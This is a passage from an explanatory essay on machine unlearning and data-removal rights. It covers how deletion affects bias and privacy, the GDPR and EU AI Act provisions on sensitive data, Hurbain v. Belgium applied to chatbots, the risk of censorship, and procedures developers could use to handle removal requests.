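These losses came from full retraining, so even a perfect unlearning method would cause them. De Min and colleagues reduced them by showing the network the group's remaining pictures more often. If a group's share of the data falls from 10% to 5%, each remaining picture gets twice the weight. This brought accuracy for African Americans in their twenties back to 69.6%. It helped less on a small collection of bird photographs, probably because the network saw the same few pictures repeatedly.

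Deletion can also teach a model a false pattern. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men in a training set hold right-wing views, and half of those 500 ask to have their data deleted. Only a third of the remaining men are right-wing, so the model may then predict that men in general lean left. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, tested this with a model that answers questions about pictures of invented people. Retraining without half of the right-wing men raised the difference between how the model judged men and women who were not in its training data from 4.25 to 30.42 points. Their own method, FAUN, cut the difference to 0.18 points but removed less of the information, since the model still answered 34.8% of the questions about the deleted men correctly, compared with 17.2% after retraining.

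The effect of deletion on bias also depends on whose data is deleted. In *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025), deleting data about the disadvantaged group increased bias more than deleting the same share of the advantaged group's data. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) removed the label "young woman" from an image classifier, which then tended to label young women as old. This is weaker evidence because they deleted no training data and the classifier had to choose from the remaining labels.

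When people with unusual data ask for its removal, the model may also forget it less completely. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked partly with emails from the energy company Enron, in which Houston's telephone area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's once. In the emails that a model was going to unlearn, they changed only the area codes, replacing them with the rarest one. After unlearning, the altered emails leaked at least 20% more information about whether they had been in the training data, in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. The paper counts any rare value as "minority" data, and someone with a rare illness or surname could have the same problem.

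Deleting one person's data can expose another person's data. Cianfarani and Cohen cite an experiment in which researchers removed the training items that were easiest to detect in a model, and other items then became easier to detect.

Groups can use these effects deliberately. If only two documents in the training data explain how to repair a certain loom, the model can still learn the repair when one author has their document deleted, but not when both do. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance novelists that votes on whether all its members should request deletion. In their experiments, requesters who chose the most valuable pictures damaged image classifiers clearly more than requesters who chose at random. Such a campaign could be a fair way for authors to put pressure on a company, or an attempt by a competitor to spoil its model.

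None of this seems a good reason to refuse a member of a minority who wants their data removed. Nobody owes a company their data so that its product works for people like them. The developer profits from the model, so it should pay for the repair, by reweighting the remaining data or recruiting volunteers, and should test the new version on each group before releasing it.

### Data that a company needs in order to be fair

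Reweighting pictures, or comparing how a model treats different groups of real people, requires knowing which group each picture or person belongs to. But the GDPR forbids companies to process data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other traits unless an exception applies. An employer that wants to know whether its screening software turns away candidates from an ethnic minority can't simply start recording every candidate's ethnic origin.

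Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, in its original form, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not do. They must limit and document access, record why they needed the data, and not pass it on. They must also delete it when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that updates its software a year later may therefore have to ask people about their origin again.

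In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, and to the companies that use them. In negotiations, member states wanted to keep the condition of strict necessity. Parliament approved a package of amendments to the act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Even a wide exception only permits a company to use the data. Candidates can still decline to state their origin, and if enough do, the test will miss the bias against them.

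Marino and colleagues think a company that breaks the act's rules on training data cannot remedy the breach by unlearning, because those rules apply to the dataset, not the model. They acknowledge that courts or lawmakers would have to settle this.

A correction can also require personal data. For a model to keep saying that the dentist has a licence, its developer needs a record of the licence. If she later has the developer erase everything about her, it also loses the record that the old accusation was false, and the next collection of web pages may bring the accusation back. Companies that send out advertising deal with a similar problem by keeping a list of people who don't want any. The developer could store her name and the false claim separately from the training data and use them only to detect the claim if it reappears. She should decide whether it does this, since some people would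 rather risk the return of a falsehood than stay on a list.

### When the law lets a company refuse

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets a company refuse a request to erase personal data as far as it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, legal duties, tasks in the public interest (including public health), or legal claims. The company can also refuse if erasure would make archiving in the public interest, research or statistics impossible or seriously impair them.

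A newspaper can rely on freedom of expression to defend its archive. A developer has a weaker case for its training data, though its users' interest in learning about matters such as a minister's conviction should count. The research exception will rarely help the developer of a commercial chatbot. Even if training counts as research, leaving out one forum post by someone like Ines would not seriously impair that research. The exception is more likely to help a historian who trains a small model on the letters of 200 camp survivors, because a few deletions could distort the result.

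Legal claims can bring copyright into conflict with privacy. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted to search them for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025. Article 17(3) of the EU's GDPR similarly reflects the idea that deleting data should not destroy someone else's evidence. A court can lessen the conflict by requiring the company to store the data separately, for a limited time, and only for use in the case.

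The EU may change the balance further. The Commission's separate proposal on data law would require a developer who finds sensitive data in a training set or model to remove them, unless that takes disproportionate effort. The developer would then have to keep them out of the model's outputs, which would make suppression a lawful substitute for removal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their own position, which would open up personal data for AI training and is likely to cause controversy.

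### A road accident in the newspaper archive

In 1994 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir reported that a doctor had caused a car accident in which two people died, and it gave his full name. He was convicted in 2000 and legally rehabilitated in 2006, which cleared his record. Le Soir put its archive online in 2008. In 2010 the doctor asked the paper to remove the article or his name, and it refused. Belgian courts ordered it to replace his name with the letter X in the online version. Its publisher, Patrick Hurbain, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the order violated the freedom of the press.

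In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the court ruled against Hurbain by 12 votes to 5. It accepted that press archives should normally stay intact, but set out seven factors that can justify an exception. The right-hand column of the table describes how each factor would change if a chatbot told people about the accident.

| Factor | What the court found | If a model tells the story |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | A criminal matter, but not an exceptionally serious one, and it had attracted little publicity | The same, if the model gets the facts right |
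| Time passed | 16 years between the article and the request | The model may leave out the date |
| Present public interest | Little, beyond the general subject of road safety | The same |
| The person's prominence and conduct | A private individual who had not sought attention | The same |
| Harm from continued access | Patients and colleagues could easily find the article by his name | Probably greater, because the model may mention the accident to people who only wanted a doctor |
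| Accessibility | Free to read online | Greater, since nobody has to find or open the article |
| Effect on the press | Limited, because the original article remained in the archive | Much smaller, because the newspaper doesn't have to change anything |

The last three factors favour the doctor more strongly against a developer than they did against Le Soir. Hurbain's best argument was that an archive loses its value as evidence if people can have it altered. A chatbot's answers are not evidence of what a newspaper printed in 1994, and they change with every new version. The remedy could also be narrower than the one in Belgium. The model could still describe the accident to someone researching drunk driving without naming the driver.

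However, a developer who suppresses the accident hides what every source reports about it, whereas an order against Le Soir affects one article in one newspaper. If most people ask a chatbot and never open an archive, a fact that the model omits may be practically forgotten even though the article survives. That seems acceptable for this doctor, since the aim was for the accident to be forgotten. It would not be acceptable if he had applied to run a campaign against drunk driving, or if a second accident had shown a pattern.

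### Removal as a tool for the powerful

The doctor was a private individual, but people with a reputation to protect also ask to be forgotten. De Min and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the right to be forgotten in which 44.4% of the requests about news sites concerned professional wrongdoing or crimes. Floridi fears that governments and criminals could use unlearning for censorship and propaganda, and that companies might use it more quietly, by leaving out facts as a form of public relations. Such omissions may be harder to notice than a blacked-out line in a newspaper, because the model just gives a shorter answer.

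Government censorship is a real danger, but unlearning adds less to it than it may seem. A government that controls a developer can already keep documents out of the training data or add an instruction to the system prompt. Unlearning also damages unrelated knowledge, so a censor may well prefer a filter. A minister who merely dislikes an accurate account of a failed policy has no valid ground for complaint.

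This reply depends on someone judging complaints honestly. A developer who wants a government contract has a motive to judge the minister's request justified, and the public would not find out. Outsiders need to see how many requests from officials and companies a developer grants, and on what grounds.

### When the procedure replaces the right

The opposite worry is that developers will grant requests too mechanically. Suppose a developer runs an unlearning program on Ines's forum post, sends her a certificate and goes on copying posts from the same forum. Hutson and colleagues warn that unlearning may meet the letter of a legal duty without serving its purpose, and they criticise the idea that engineers can build privacy into a system once and for all. Aslam and colleagues add that researchers seldom state which moral good unlearning is meant to protect, so their work can look like mere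 technical compliance.

Ines might answer that she doesn't care whether the developer is sorry, as long as the program works and her employer can't learn about her epilepsy. A formal procedure also leaves a record that an auditor can check. The criticism is strongest when the developer offers the certificate instead of answering her complaint. If she objected to the copying of posts, the developer should tell her whether it will stop copying them, which can't be determined by measuring the model.

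### Who should decide, and how

At present, the developer usually makes the first decision on a request. If it refuses a request under the GDPR, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Google has had to handle requests this way since *Google Spain*, which makes a company the judge of a dispute in which it has a stake. Sending every request to a regulator would be fairer in principle, but judging by noyb's complaints, people might wait a long time. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to decide clear cases and for an independent body to decide those about public figures, crimes and professional conduct.

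The person requesting removal should first show who they are. Marino and colleagues mention fake deletion requests as a way to attack a model, and someone could also try to have a rival's achievements erased. The GDPR lets a company ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about someone's identity. The company should not demand a passport from a user who has already logged in to the account the request is about.

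The proof required has to depend on the complaint. Someone who complains that a model exposes private information can show its answer, but someone who says that an answer is false must offer some evidence. Otherwise, a company could have accurate reports about its pollution removed just by denying them. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the EU's highest court held that people who want a search engine to remove links to false information must provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but don't first have to win a case against the website. The search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself. A model's developer should perhaps do more, at least when the model produced the false statement on its own and there is no website to sue.

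Others, such as a newspaper whose reporting would disappear from the model's answers, may deserve to hear about a removal request before the developer grants it. But telling them can defeat the purpose of the removal. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority objected to Google telling websites which links it had removed and who had asked, because the websites could then publish the same page at a new address. A developer could describe the disputed information to the newspaper without naming the person who complained, though in a case like the doctor's the newspaper would easily guess who it was.

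The developer should also publish its reasons, without naming private individuals. For example, it might report that a private person asked it to remove a spent conviction, and that it blocked the conviction in answers about that person but not in answers about the law. It should name governments, politicians and large companies that make requests, unless doing so would expose something private.

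Finally, both sides need a way to appeal. The person who asked for removal can go to the authority, but a historian who finds that a model no longer answers questions about a scandal usually has nowhere to go. People must also be able to request deletion later. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a company that lets people test a model and request deletion before it publishes the parameters. In their example, Bob sees that the model doesn't reveal anything about him and makes no request. The company then unlearns other people's data, which changes the model, and the published version outputs his personal information. By then he has missed the deadline, and anyone can download the parameters.

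Developers' own request forms cover only part of this procedure. In 2023, after the Italian ban, OpenAI introduced a form on which it asked for the person's name, their country and prompts that had made ChatGPT mention them. OpenAI warned that it would weigh privacy against freedom of expression. Meta opened a form the same year for personal information it had obtained from third parties for AI training, and some artists who used it complained that Meta wanted proof that their data appeared in a model's answers. In 2025 Meta also let people in the EU object to training on their public posts, and didn't require them to show any output. This suits someone like Ines better, because she may object to the training and have no bad answer to show.
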